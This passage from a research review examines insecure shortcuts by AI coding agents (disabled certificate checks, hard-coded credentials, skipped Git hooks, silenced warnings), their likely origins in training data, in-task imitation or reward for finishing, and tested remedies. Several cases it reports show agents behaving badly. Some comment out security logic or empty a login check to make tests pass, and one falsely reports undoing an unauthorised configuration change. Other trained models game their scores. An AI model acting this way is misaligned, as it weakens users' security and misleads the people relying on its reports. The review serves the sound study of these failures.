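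The size of the change matters too. Among pull requests with 1,000 lines or more, 53.6 percent had a smell. The rate varied less by agent, from 34.9 percent for Codex to 45.5 percent for Copilot.

The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents write worse configuration than people do. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) has one, but it covers sustainability smells instead of security smells. It compared 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests, matched by repository and period. The agents introduced a smell in 10.4 percent of cases and the people in 10.3 percent, and the smells depended more on the task and the repository than on the author. If security smells follow the same pattern, much of the 38.9 percent reflects how both people and agents write these files in those projects.

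### Who leaked the real credentials

Text that looks like a password is often a placeholder or a test value. Sakib and colleagues examined 272 of the flagged credentials and found that 74 were genuine. People introduced 50 of these (67.6 percent) and agents introduced 24 (32.4 percent).

One likely reason is that the person has the real key and the agent doesn't. An agent can write the code that connects to a payment service, but the code can't run until someone supplies a working key. Users had also supplied most of the real secrets that Khanmohammadi and colleagues found in conversations with ChatGPT.

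With 74 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the human share runs from about 56 to 77 percent, so the human majority is unlikely to be due to chance. But the split depends on the accuracy of the authorship labels, and a commit under a person's name may contain a line that an agent wrote on that person's machine. The agents' 24 secrets are not harmless, but they affect at most 0.6 percent of the pull requests studied.

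Sakib and colleagues report that automated and human review together missed 60 of the 74 genuine secrets (81.1 percent) before the code was merged. In their chart, an automated tool rather than a human reviewer was the first to flag each of the other 14, including four flagged by Qodo and three by GitHub Advanced Security.

The same chart labels the 60 missed secrets "silently removed". If someone did remove them without comment, that person had noticed them, so "missed" overstates the failure. The secrets remain in the project's history, so removing them helps only if the owner also revoked them.

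Many projects have only one person who could notice an insecure setting in an agent's pull request. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes repositories with one to five contributors and more than 30 agent pull requests in a quarter, where most of those pull requests followed a single-reviewer workflow.

### Pull requests that nobody discussed

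In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the 38.9 percent. They studied "silent" agent pull requests, which someone merged or closed without any comments. The agent may still have described its change in detail. Of 7,191 agent pull requests to popular Python projects in AIDev, 5,015 (70 percent) had no comments, and 4,762 of those had been merged or closed.

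The researchers ran Semgrep, a scanner that compares code with a set of security rules, on each project before and after the change. For rejected pull requests, they merged the change into a local copy to see what it would have done. The number of vulnerabilities stayed the same in 98.53 percent of pull requests and changed in about 70.

Both results can be true because the two studies looked at different files and counted different things. Suppose an agent's pull request adds a CI file that names three outside components by tag, puts `chmod 777 /data` in a shell script, and moves a Python request with `verify=False` from one file to another. Sakib and colleagues would count about four smells. Hasan and colleagues would count no change, because their Python rules don't cover the CI file or the shell script, and the moved request counts as one vulnerability removed and one added.

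In a net count, weaknesses introduced and weaknesses fixed also cancel out. Among the silent pull requests by Cursor that projects accepted, 9.8 percent introduced one type of weakness and 9.8 percent fixed the same type. Similar matches appear for most of the other agents. After checking by hand, Hasan and colleagues concluded that the matches were probably coincidences. Alternatively, the comparison may count a weakness as both fixed and introduced when an edit moves it.

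Codex made 4,557 of the 4,762 silent pull requests and also had the lowest smell rate in the other study. Many of the changes were probably small, since about 60 percent left the code's complexity, a measure of how many paths a program can take, unchanged.

Another selection from the same collection had a very different rate. Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep on 675 agent pull requests, in several programming languages, whose titles or descriptions concerned security. They counted new findings without subtracting those each pull request had fixed. By that measure, 104 pull requests (15.4 percent) introduced at least one possible weakness. The most common type was a search pattern that can take extremely long to run, which is unrelated to getting past an error. Hard-coded credentials accounted for 48 of the 853 findings.

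### Agents compared with people

Credentials are the only insecure shortcut for which there are large counts of both agent and human work.

| Source | What it counted | Agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a possible hard-coded credential, all five agents | 0.9% | 2.2% (people) |
| Kraishan | The same, Claude Code only | 3.3% | 2.2% (people) |
| GitGuardian | Public commits in 2025 with an exposed credential, Claude Code only | 3.2% | 1.5% (all commits) |

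Kraishan used text patterns to search the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The human pull requests came from repositories that agents also contributed to, but many of the agents' pull requests came from elsewhere, so the groups are not fully matched. The patterns don't distinguish real passwords from placeholders, and they don't cover certificate checks or file permissions.

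Claude Code's higher rate in this study is based on about eight of its 241 pull requests. Its pull requests were also longer, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people's, and a longer change has more places where a password could appear.

Commit length may also explain much of the difference GitGuardian found. From April 2025, commits co-authored by Claude Code had about twice as many lines as the average commit. If they also contained about twice as many secrets, the number of secrets per line was roughly the same.

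In GitGuardian's monthly figures, the rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, matching the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the rate had already started to fall after August, and the users also changed as Claude Code went from 22 public commits in January to 2.16 million in December.

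However, the annual and monthly figures are inconsistent. The average for the year cannot be 32 secrets per 1,000 commits if no month exceeded 31, and December's low rate should pull the average down further because that month had over a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits. The two figures probably come from different counts, one of which may leave out repositories with extreme leak rates, as GitGuardian says it does to avoid distortion. The claim that Claude Code commits leaked twice as often is therefore less certain than it looks.

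GitGuardian also stresses that a person decides what to commit. Its count does not distinguish keys written by Claude Code from those written by the programmer. In some cases, a key may be in the file because of a product's setup instructions. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, and notes that popular setup guides include instructions to put the key directly in the file.

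*SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real sessions with coding agents, reports worse results. "Vibe-coded" commits, in which the agent writes practically everything, introduced Semgrep-detectable vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits by people alone. For commits that people and agents wrote together, the rate was only about 1.2 times as high. The difference could arise because human attention prevents mistakes, or because people who leave everything to an agent tend to be less experienced or to work on throwaway projects, where they'd accept weaker code from anyone.

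### Searching directly for disabled checks

*Nothing Breaks* (2026) comes closest to counting the shortcut behind `verify=False`. Part of the study examines whether agents in practice remove signature verification, the check that software comes from its stated maker and that nobody has altered it. The study searched 711,923 agent file changes in AIDev, using patterns fixed in advance.

Agents edited release or CI files 9,659 times, and only 23 of those edits mentioned a tool that verifies signatures. Seven of the 23 added verification, and none removed it or let a release continue after a failed check. This is weak evidence that agents leave such checks alone, because there were few to remove.

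A broader search for options that disable verification produced nine matches, and a manual check confirmed two of them. In two unrelated Dockerfiles, an agent's pull request had added `--trusted-host` to a pip install command. The option makes pip accept a server even if it has no valid certificate, as `-k` does for curl. The study includes no information on whether a certificate error came first or whether a user had asked for the option.

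Disabled certificate checks also seem to be uncommon in agents' pull requests. Improper certificate validation was not among the ten most frequent weaknesses that Rabbi and colleagues found, so it can account for at most 14 of their 853 findings.

Agents also try to improve security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 agent pull requests in AIDev that dealt with security, about 4 percent of the total. Most of this work supported security indirectly, through tests, documentation, configuration and better error handling. Projects merged these pull requests less often than others and took longer to decide on them.

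These searches find only what an agent saved in a file. If an agent runs `curl -k` in a terminal to download a package and then commits working code, the repository contains no sign of the disabled check. Kozak and colleagues, who found an insecure step in about one in five test runs, could see every command, so their rate is not comparable with the rates from repositories. A low count in AIDev also does not mean that agents rarely use `-k` while they work.

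### Skipped hooks leave no record

Skipped pre-commit hooks are even harder to find. A Git commit records the project's files, author, date, message and parent commits, but not the options used in the command or which hooks ran. `git commit --no-verify` therefore leaves the same record as an ordinary `git commit`, so no one could count the skipped hooks even with a copy of every public repository on GitHub.

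The repository doesn't show which machines had the hook, either. Git keeps active hooks in a local folder that it doesn't copy when someone clones the project. *Aether.jl* (2026), a program that simulates magnetised gas and dust, stores its hook alongside the code, but each user has to enable it once in every clone. An agent in a fresh clone where nobody has enabled the hook can commit without the check, even if it never uses `--no-verify`.

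A researcher could rerun a project's checks on its old commits, but the results would not reliably show whether an agent had skipped the commit hook. A commit may fail because it came from a machine without the hook or with an older version of the linter, and a commit may pass even though the agent skipped the hook, because the code happened to be clean.

The hook in *Aether.jl* leaves better evidence because it rejects any code change unless the same commit includes a journal entry about the session that produced the change. If a commit changes code without an entry, the hook cannot have run properly, although the commit doesn't show whether the person or the agent bypassed it.

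The same difficulty affects other instructions that developers write for agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically worked out which of these instructions a researcher can verify from the agent's commits. The commits easily show whether an agent put tests in a particular folder as instructed, but if the code has no faults, they don't show whether it ran the linter before each commit.

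Session records contain the agent's commands, so a researcher could search them for `--no-verify`, which skips local Git hooks, and read the error that came before it. No one seems to have published a count of these cases. The result of a server-side check appears on the pull request, but it doesn't show whether the local hook ran.

### Silenced warnings

Comments that silence a linter stay in the file, so researchers could count the ones that agents add. No one seems to have published such a count, or a count of the linter rules that agents delete from a project's settings.

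A useful count of comments that silence warnings would have to separate the justified ones from the rest. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles warnings from the code scanner SonarQube. The agent first decides whether a warning is correct. If it is, the agent repairs the code, and if not, it silences the warning, guided by its reasoning from the first step. The agent therefore silences warnings deliberately, though it may misjudge the code and silence a correct one.

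Anyone counting these comments would also have to consider how much each one hides. In SonarQube, `//NOSONAR` silences every rule on one line of Java. The `@SuppressWarnings` annotation can silence a single rule throughout a method or class, including in code added later. *CodeCureAgent* tells its model to prefer `//NOSONAR` for this reason. But if the line contains a hard-coded password as well as a harmless style fault, `//NOSONAR` hides both.

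Hasan and colleagues' study of silent pull requests offers some indirect evidence. They ran the Python linter Pylint before and after each change. The number of warnings rose in 30.6 percent of cases, fell in 9.7 percent and stayed the same in the rest. The most common warnings were for long lines and duplicated code. Agents evidently left many warnings visible, and most projects still merged the changes, perhaps because they did not use Pylint or did not enforce it.

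Decreases in the warning count are harder to interpret. Pylint normally skips a rule where a comment disables it, so a pull request that silences a warning is counted the same way as one that fixes the code. A researcher would have to search the added lines for such comments to tell the two apart.

### Incidents that users reported

The issues that users file on GitHub can describe events that never reach a commit. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. Annotators read the candidates and accepted 547 as genuine safety failures during ordinary work, rating 326 of them high or critical.

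More than 65 percent of the incidents arose while the agent was fixing a bug or handling setup and configuration. Error messages are common in these jobs, but people may also give agents these jobs most often. People file an issue when something has gone wrong, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, so the 547 cases do not give a failure rate. Most of the categories, such as deleted data and false claims of success, also have little to do with insecure shortcuts.

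One of the reports describes an agent that got past failing tests by commenting out security logic. Hasan and Biswas rated its severity 3 out of 5, the level they use for silent damage. The report is an anecdote, but it closely resembles the experiment by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code replaced a login check with a comment.

In another anecdote, from September 2025, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing anything already there. According to the user, the agent changed the service's configuration file, `wrangler.toml`, and the system then failed to start. The agent said it had undone the change when it had not. The user does not describe the loss of any protection, so this is evidence of an unauthorised configuration change and a false report, but not of an insecure shortcut.

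Hasan and Biswas point out that public reports often leave out the exact prompt. A reader can learn that an agent commented out a security check, but usually not what the agent had read beforehand. Without that, nobody can tell whether the idea came from its training, a web page it had opened, or code already in the project.

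## Whether the habit comes from Q&amp;A sites

It is plausible but unproven that agents get these shortcuts from Q&A sites. An agent that runs `curl -k` may have learned the option from Stack Overflow, but it could also have learned it from ordinary code, found it in a project file, or come to rely on it because its training rewarded finishing tasks. Experiments show that training data and nearby code both affect what a model writes. However, none of them separates the effect of Q&A text from that of the other sources, and they provide little direct evidence about disabled certificate checks or `chmod 777`.

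### Four ways a model could acquire a shortcut

Agents could most directly pick up the habit from pretraining on Q&A threads, which usually quote the error first and give the answers below it. If the habit comes from these threads, agents should use a shortcut mainly after an error that the threads answer with it, and most often when the popular answers to that error are insecure.

Pretraining on repositories and tutorials could have the same result, because programmers have already copied the shortcuts into them. This code usually contains the shortcut without the error that prompted it. A model that learned from such code should sometimes write `verify=False` in a new script before any error has occurred. The agents that set files and directories to 666 or 777 as a precaution fit this prediction.

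The agent may be imitating a file or web page that it reads during the task, in which case the model may not have learned the habit in training. If so, the same model should use the shortcut often in a project that already contains it, and rarely in one that doesn't when it has no web access.

The habit could also come from training that rewards finishing tasks. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If a test checks only that a file arrived, a download with `curl -k` scores as well as one with the right certificate authority, and it takes fewer steps. If so, the shortcut should become more common during this training, and agents should also bypass protections in ways that no Q&A answer mentions.

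| Route | How `curl -k` could reach the agent | What should make it rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on Q&A text | Answers to questions about certificate errors | Training data without Q&A text |
| Pretraining on copied code | Install scripts, tutorials and manuals | Training data without those lines |
| Imitation during the task | A script in the project or a web page the agent opens | A clean project and no web access |
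| Training that rewards finishing | Practice tasks in which the option made a download succeed | A score that falls when the agent disables a check |

An agent's use of `curl -k` could have come by any of the four routes, because the command is short and common and looks the same in a forum answer, a manual and a build script. An agent could even find the option in an error message, since older versions of curl named it when a certificate check failed.

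One route can also lead to another. If a programmer pasted a Stack Overflow answer into a public project in 2014, a model may have learned the line from that project, and an agent working on the project today may copy it from the file. Stack Overflow is the original source in both cases, even if the model never saw the thread. Researchers can identify the last step by experimenting on models, but they need the code's history to find the original source.

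### Q&A text in training data

Some published training sets deliberately include Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. It supplied about 2 percent of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA model (2023), compared with 4.5 percent from GitHub and 67 percent from Common Crawl, a general copy of the web. The Pile, a public training set that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, took about 5 percent of its text from Stack Exchange. Both sets are old, and most companies do not publish these figures for their current models.

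Even a small share of the training data could matter a great deal for one error. Most web pages never mention `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, so Stack Exchange may make up far more than 2 percent of the passages that do. Meta also sorted the answers to each question from highest score to lowest, so if the top-scoring answer was insecure, it came straight after the question in the training text. Other websites republish Stack Overflow answers, so leaving out the Stack Exchange portion would still leave some of them in the training data.

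When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for possible sources of an answer. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data for its OLMo models and a tool called OLMoTrace, which finds passages in that data that match a model's answer word for word. This works well for long, unusual passages, but a search for `verify=False` would probably return very many matches from forums, manuals and projects, without showing which ones influenced the model.

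### Faults shared by training code and model code

Another approach is to compare the weaknesses in training data with those in model output. ChatGPT's answers and the posted answers shared only about a quarter of their weaknesses, which is evidence against literal copying but not against learned habits.

Insecure code does get into training sets. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) describes a scan of about 4.4 million open-source functions used to fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The scanner flagged 219,723 functions (4.98 percent) as low quality. About a fifth of those, roughly 44,000 functions or 1 percent of the set, had a security problem. About a quarter of the 44,000 loaded untrusted data unsafely, which is a serious weakness but not a shortcut for getting past an error message.

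*Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compared Java code from four models with code written by people. Half of the 1,000 tasks came from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow, and the human code came from the textbooks' solutions and highly rated Stack Overflow answers. Automatic tools counted code smells, which are signs of poor design or style. Across 25 programming topics, those with the most smells in human code also tended to have the most in model code. The correlation ranged from 0.67 for Falcon to 0.77 for Codex, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

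The tasks could produce this correlation. Human solutions averaged 2.2 smells on text strings and 6.9 on inheritance, a way of building one class of objects from another, while the models averaged 3.0 and 9.0. Programs about inheritance are usually more complex, and Paul and colleagues found that smells increased with complexity in both human and model code. A model that had never seen Stack Overflow might therefore show a similar pattern. The models also did better than people on some topics, such as regular expressions (patterns for searching text), where their code had 17 percent fewer smells. All four models date from 2021 to 2023, and the smells concerned design and style, not security.

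Paul and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did include security. In 2022, Siddiq and other researchers searched three training sets for ordinary smells and security smells, then trained ten small models on those sets. The most frequent smells in the training sets were also the most frequent in the models' code. The researchers did not test this relationship statistically or show that the smells in the training sets caused those in the models' code.

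Instead of counting smells in finished code, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, measured how strongly a model expects them. They gave CodeLlama and Mistral real Python functions that contained smells. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the smelly part, they recorded the probability p that the model assigned to it, given everything before it. If the smell runs from token i to token j, its score is the average:

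score = (pᵢ + … + pⱼ) / (j − i + 1)

For 10 of the 13 types of smell, the average score was above 0.5, but the models could still write those smells less than half the time. If a smell has five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its score is 0.8, but the chance of writing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The models also saw the preceding code from the same function, which may have made the smell more likely. Velasco and colleagues believe the models learned the smells from public code, but say a separate study would have to confirm it.

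### Models trained on cleaned code

To test whether training data causes the smells, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same. *Clean Code, Better Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 450,000 Python functions from GitHub. A scanner found 203,180 smells of ten types, including unclear names and functions with too many inputs. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the affected code, which removed 91.6 percent of the smells. In a sample of 50 projects, 91.3 percent of the rewritten cases worked as before.

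They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on the original functions and one on the cleaned ones. Each version then wrote 1,000 functions from descriptions that were not in its fine-tuning data.

| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After training on the original code | After training on the cleaned code | Difference between the two trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 152 | 159 | 62 | 61.0% |
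| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 126 | 154 | 26 | 83.1% |

Training on the cleaned code reduced code smells in every model, while training on the original code increased them. The models trained on cleaned code also filled in missing lines more accurately, so reducing smells did not make their code less likely to work. This is good evidence that models learn coding habits from the code they train on.

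This is weaker evidence about insecure shortcuts, because about two thirds of the code smells in the training set were badly formed names and none of the ten types concerned security. A model can change how it names things and still respond to a certificate error in the same way. Some of the effect may also come from the trained models learning the general style of the model that cleaned the code.

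Fine-tuning also comes after a model has already learned a great deal. A shortcut that appeared many times in pretraining may be harder to remove than a naming habit. Because all the functions came from GitHub, Xue and colleagues could not show whether Q&A text has the same effect.

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new model-written programs made the resulting code more secure without making it less useful. The training set included only programs that an automatic judge considered free of vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on code without a careful security review could have the opposite effect. Since the programs were newly generated, the result supports a general link between training data and security but is not evidence that the insecure habits come from Stack Overflow.

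### A file-server snippet that spread for years

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced one insecure snippet from a code-sharing page to forums, projects and finally chatbots. The snippet is a small web server for Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The server appends the path in a visitor's request to the name of the folder it is supposed to share, then returns the file at that location.

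The weakness is path traversal. Suppose the server shares the folder `/home/myapp/` and a visitor requests `../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` moves up one level, so the server returns the system file `/etc/passwd`. The snippet needs a check that rejects requests for files outside the shared folder.

The oldest copy the researchers found was a Gist from 2010. Commenters pointed out the weakness in 2012 and 2014, but someone then tested the code and declared it safe. The same argument recurred in 2018. The tests were misleading because browsers and curl normally remove the `..` parts before they send a request. With curl, the problem appears only with the `--path-as-is` option, which an attacker can also use.

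By then the snippet had reached better-known sites. A community document for Mozilla developers contained it from 2015 until somebody fixed it in 2022. It appeared on Stack Overflow in late 2015 and again under another question in 2016, where a user suspected the weakness but could not confirm it. One of those Stack Overflow pages has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught the snippet.

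Akhoundali and colleagues then searched GitHub for copies, using the snippet's key terms, and found 40,546 projects. A scanner marked 8,397 files in them as possibly vulnerable. The researchers ran as many of these files as they could in isolated containers and attacked them, succeeding in 1,756 cases. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some projects and many files would not start automatically.

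Finally, the researchers asked popular chatbots to write a file server without outside libraries, then attacked the code. Of 80 answers, 76 (95 percent) were vulnerable. When the researchers asked the chatbots to secure that code, 42 of the 80 new versions were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 answers were vulnerable.

This sequence is consistent with models having learned the weakness from copied examples, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers did not examine training data, and they consider it unclear whether GitHub projects or the forums and tutorials had more influence. They tested only whether an attack worked, not whether the code resembled the snippet. Joining a folder name to a requested path is an obvious way to write a file server, so models could have produced the same weakness without copying it, as some programmers probably did.

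Even if the models did learn from copies, Stack Overflow was only one of the places the snippet passed through, and the Gist was already five years old when the snippet appeared there. The case also differs from an insecure shortcut, in which a programmer removes a protection to get past an error. Here, programmers left out a check they did not know they needed, and their tests seemed to show that the code was safe. The effect of `verify=False` is fairly clear from its name, so a model has probably seen many more warnings about it.

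### Agents that copy the code next to their task

Researchers don't need access to training data to test whether agents imitate code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task several times and changed only how secure the project's other code was. The model's training was the same each time, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that code.

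In one experiment, agents built 96 backend applications, the part of a web service that runs on the server, from 24 designs in each of four programming frameworks. The project contained either no other applications or up to five finished ones, which were all secure or all insecure and were not needed for the task. Automatic tests checked that the new application worked and then attacked it, and the researchers measured the share of runs that passed both kinds of test.

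Insecure neighbours lowered that share by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. Each of the three agents made 288 runs per condition, so a drop of a few points in one agent's results could be due to chance. The 7.8-point difference between secure and insecure neighbours is firmer evidence, and it was in the same direction for all three agents.

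The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places where the original code had once contained a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. The places came from five projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers blanked out the code at each place and asked agents to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included or lacked the check that prevents the flaw.

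One of these tasks came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, looked at similar code in another file before it filled the gap. The agent included a check that its code stayed within its allotted memory if the similar code had one, and left it out otherwise.

With insecure code nearby, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent. One likely reason the effect was larger than in the backend tasks is that agents had to read the surrounding code to fill the gap, whereas in the backend tasks they could ignore the neighbouring applications.

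The agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general. Insecure neighbours made little consistent difference when their weaknesses could not occur in the new application. When the weaknesses could occur, the largest increases were in path traversal, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser) and poorly protected credentials, such as passwords stored as plain text. Of the weaknesses in the experiment, the last is the closest to an insecure shortcut.

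The researchers also added short instructions to the tasks. The table shows the difference between results in secure and insecure C and C++ projects, from the least to the most affected model.

| Added instruction | Difference between secure and insecure projects |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid bringing in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

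The instruction to follow the existing style made agents copy more, including in the backend tasks, where it doubled the drop for the model GLM 5.3 from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In those tasks, the warning about bugs removed the drop for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the style instruction, so it probably made agents rely less on all existing code.

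A general reminder about security improved results everywhere but did not stop the copying. With this reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure C and C++ code in every run when the nearby code was secure, but in only 68 percent of runs when the nearby code was insecure.

Models do not always copy faults from the code they read. Paul and colleagues describe a study in which Feischl and Kern had models translate programs from one language to another. The translations had code smells typical of the new language instead of inheriting those of the original, which suggests that the models had learned the new smells in training. However, many smells are specific to one language, so the original may have contained few that a model could copy.

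The flaws that Sun and colleagues studied were weaknesses in web applications and memory handling, not configuration shortcuts. A shortcut like `verify=False` is easier to notice than a missing memory check because it is visible in a single line. Agents might therefore reject it more often, or they might copy it more easily because it takes so little effort. The agents had no network access in the C and C++ tasks, so those results do not show whether they would imitate a Stack Overflow answer they had opened during the task.

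### What the agents' explanations can prove

Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents why they had written their insecure C and C++ code that way. In 76.5 percent of cases, the agents attributed the choice to similar, equally insecure code elsewhere in the project. When asked instead whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. The researchers put each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so one answer could not influence the other.

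An explanation like this does not prove what caused the choice. The model writes it afterwards, with the files it opened still in its context, and "I followed the existing code" would sound plausible whether or not it was true. The researchers also questioned agents only about insecure code. If agents gave the same explanation for code that ignored the nearby example, their explanations would be very weak evidence.

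The comparison between secure and insecure projects is better evidence, because the researchers controlled which version the agent saw. The explanations are consistent with that comparison, and a researcher can also use them to identify which file to examine, then check the record of the run to see whether the agent opened that file before it wrote the code.

The 69.9 percent figure shows that agents could often recognise the flaw, but not that they were aware of it while writing the code. Asking about bugs prompts a model to look for one, just as asking for a security review leads models to find more weaknesses in a user's code. Without such a question, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8 percent of its insecure runs, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9 percent, and the other three models never did.

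Training may also have influenced these results, since all the projects are public. In 64 percent of its runs, GLM 5.3 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the original code. The researchers could not check whether it remembered the code correctly or which version it remembered. If it did know the original code, that did not stop it from copying the insecure example.

### Training that rewards finishing

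If a model is rewarded only for completing tasks, keeping a security protection that isn't needed for the task does not raise its reward. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code quality, gives an example of how closely a model can follow its reward. A training method called REAL rewards a model for code that passes tests and has none of the faults that certain security and maintenance scanners check for. When the reward depended only on the scanners, the model wrote trivial programs that did nothing useful. Adding the tests to the reward made this less of a problem.

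REAL shows that a model can neglect whether its code works when the score leaves that out. A model could likewise learn to drop protections if the score leaves out security, but this example does not show how often that happens or whether it affects certificate checks.

Some behaviour in the agent tests fits this explanation. Claude Code emptied a login check when the user asked it to make a test pass, and newer GPT models weakened connections more often than older ones. But newer models also differ in size, pretraining data and how many command options they can use. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Kozak and colleagues compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show what it contributed.

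Some agents also weakened a connection after errors unrelated to certificates, even though doing so could not complete the task. A learned association between failed downloads and `-k` would explain this better than a reward for finishing. Agents could have learned the association in pretraining, or in reinforcement learning on tasks where `-k` worked often enough to become a habit.

### An experiment that would separate the routes

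Researchers could separate the four routes if they controlled both the training and the test project. They would use a public training set to train four versions of the same model. The first would get all the data, and the second would get everything except Q&A text and copies of it on other websites. The third would keep the Q&A text but lose the shortcuts in repositories and tutorials, and the fourth would lose both. The researchers would replace whatever they removed with other text, so that each version trained on the same amount.

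The version trained with neither source is necessary because one source may be enough to teach the shortcut. Suppose a model trained on all the data uses `verify=False` in 20 percent of runs, and removing only the Q&A text or only the shortcuts in repositories leaves that rate unchanged. If the rate falls to 2 percent when both are removed, then either source was sufficient by itself. Without that last test, the results could be misread as showing that neither source matters.

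The researchers would make three copies of each model after this training. They would leave one unchanged and put the other two through reinforcement learning, scoring one only on finishing the task and also lowering the other's score whenever it disabled a protection. With four sets of training data, this makes 12 models.

Each model would then work in two versions of a project, without web access. The existing scripts would use `verify=False` in one version and load the certificate of the company's certificate authority in the other. The agent would have to download a file through a company proxy that causes a certificate error. The authority's certificate would be on the machine in both versions, so the agent could always finish the task safely. Additional runs with a 404 error would show whether agents also disable certificate checking when doing so cannot fix the error.

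The 12 models and two projects make 24 combinations. The researchers would need about 200 runs of each, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent between any two combinations. Training the models would cost much more than running these tests, and models small enough to be affordable might not be capable agents. Fine-tuning an existing model on different data would cost less, but it could not remove what the model had already learned.

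Researchers could run parts of the experiment with existing models. Some developers release a model both before and after its later training. Researchers could give each version the text of a certificate error and measure the probability of `verify=False`, much as Velasco and colleagues did for code smells. The later training usually includes more than reinforcement learning, so a difference would not show that the reward caused it. Imitation is easier to test, because researchers could use the method of Sun and colleagues with a current agent and change only how the project's scripts handle certificates.

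## Which remedies have been tested

Researchers have tested whether reminders, scanner reports and further training reduce the amount of insecure code that language models write, and most of these do. Nearly all the tests graded single steps or short programs, so they do not show what an agent does when the secure method fails and the task is still unfinished. Researchers have less often measured the effects of blocking insecure commands or removing the cause of the error beforehand.

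### Reminders and feedback for agents

Kozak and colleagues tried three ways of correcting the insecure steps that agents had taken in the 93 set-up tasks. The first was a security reminder in the agent's standing instructions, and the second was the same reminder sent as a separate message just before the insecure step. In the third, the detector explained what was wrong with the step and suggested a safer way to do the same thing.

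The researchers went back to each insecure step, added the new text and had the model write that step again, without rerunning the whole task. The detector then labelled the new versions, and the table shows the share it labelled secure.

| Model | Reminder at the start | Reminder just before the step | Feedback on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
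| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.8% | 48.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.7% | 62.3% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2% | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| Average | 64.5% | 65.0% | 70.1% |

Averaged across the three methods, the models ranged from 52 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 97 percent for GPT-4.1. The bottom row weights each model equally, although GPT-4.1 had only 21 of the 228 insecure steps. Weighting the models by their number of insecure steps lowers the averages to about 60 percent for each reminder and 66 percent for feedback. The gap between feedback and the reminders is about 13 steps, and several steps often came from the same run, so feedback may not work better than a reminder.

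The rates probably overstate the effect of all three methods. A model's output is partly random, so some steps might come out differently on a second try without any reminder. If 30 percent of the steps came out secure on a plain re-run, a reminder with a 65 percent success rate would account for only 35 of the 65 points. Kozak and colleagues do not report a plain re-run. The same detector also produced the feedback and graded the result, so a step with a weakness that the detector tends to miss would count as corrected.

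Feedback would correct a smaller share of insecure steps in live use, because this test included only steps that the detector had already flagged. In the labelled sample, the detector found 61 percent of the insecure steps. If feedback corrects 70 percent of those, it corrects 0.61 × 0.70 ≈ 43 percent of all insecure steps. The reminder just before an insecure step is even harder to use. Nobody knows in advance which step will be insecure, so the software would have to repeat the reminder before every step.

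The agents did not continue from the corrected steps, so the effect of the corrections on task completion is unknown. For example, an agent might replace `verify=False` with the path to a certificate file that does not exist. The detector could label that step secure, but the next command would fail, and the agent might then return to the shortcut.

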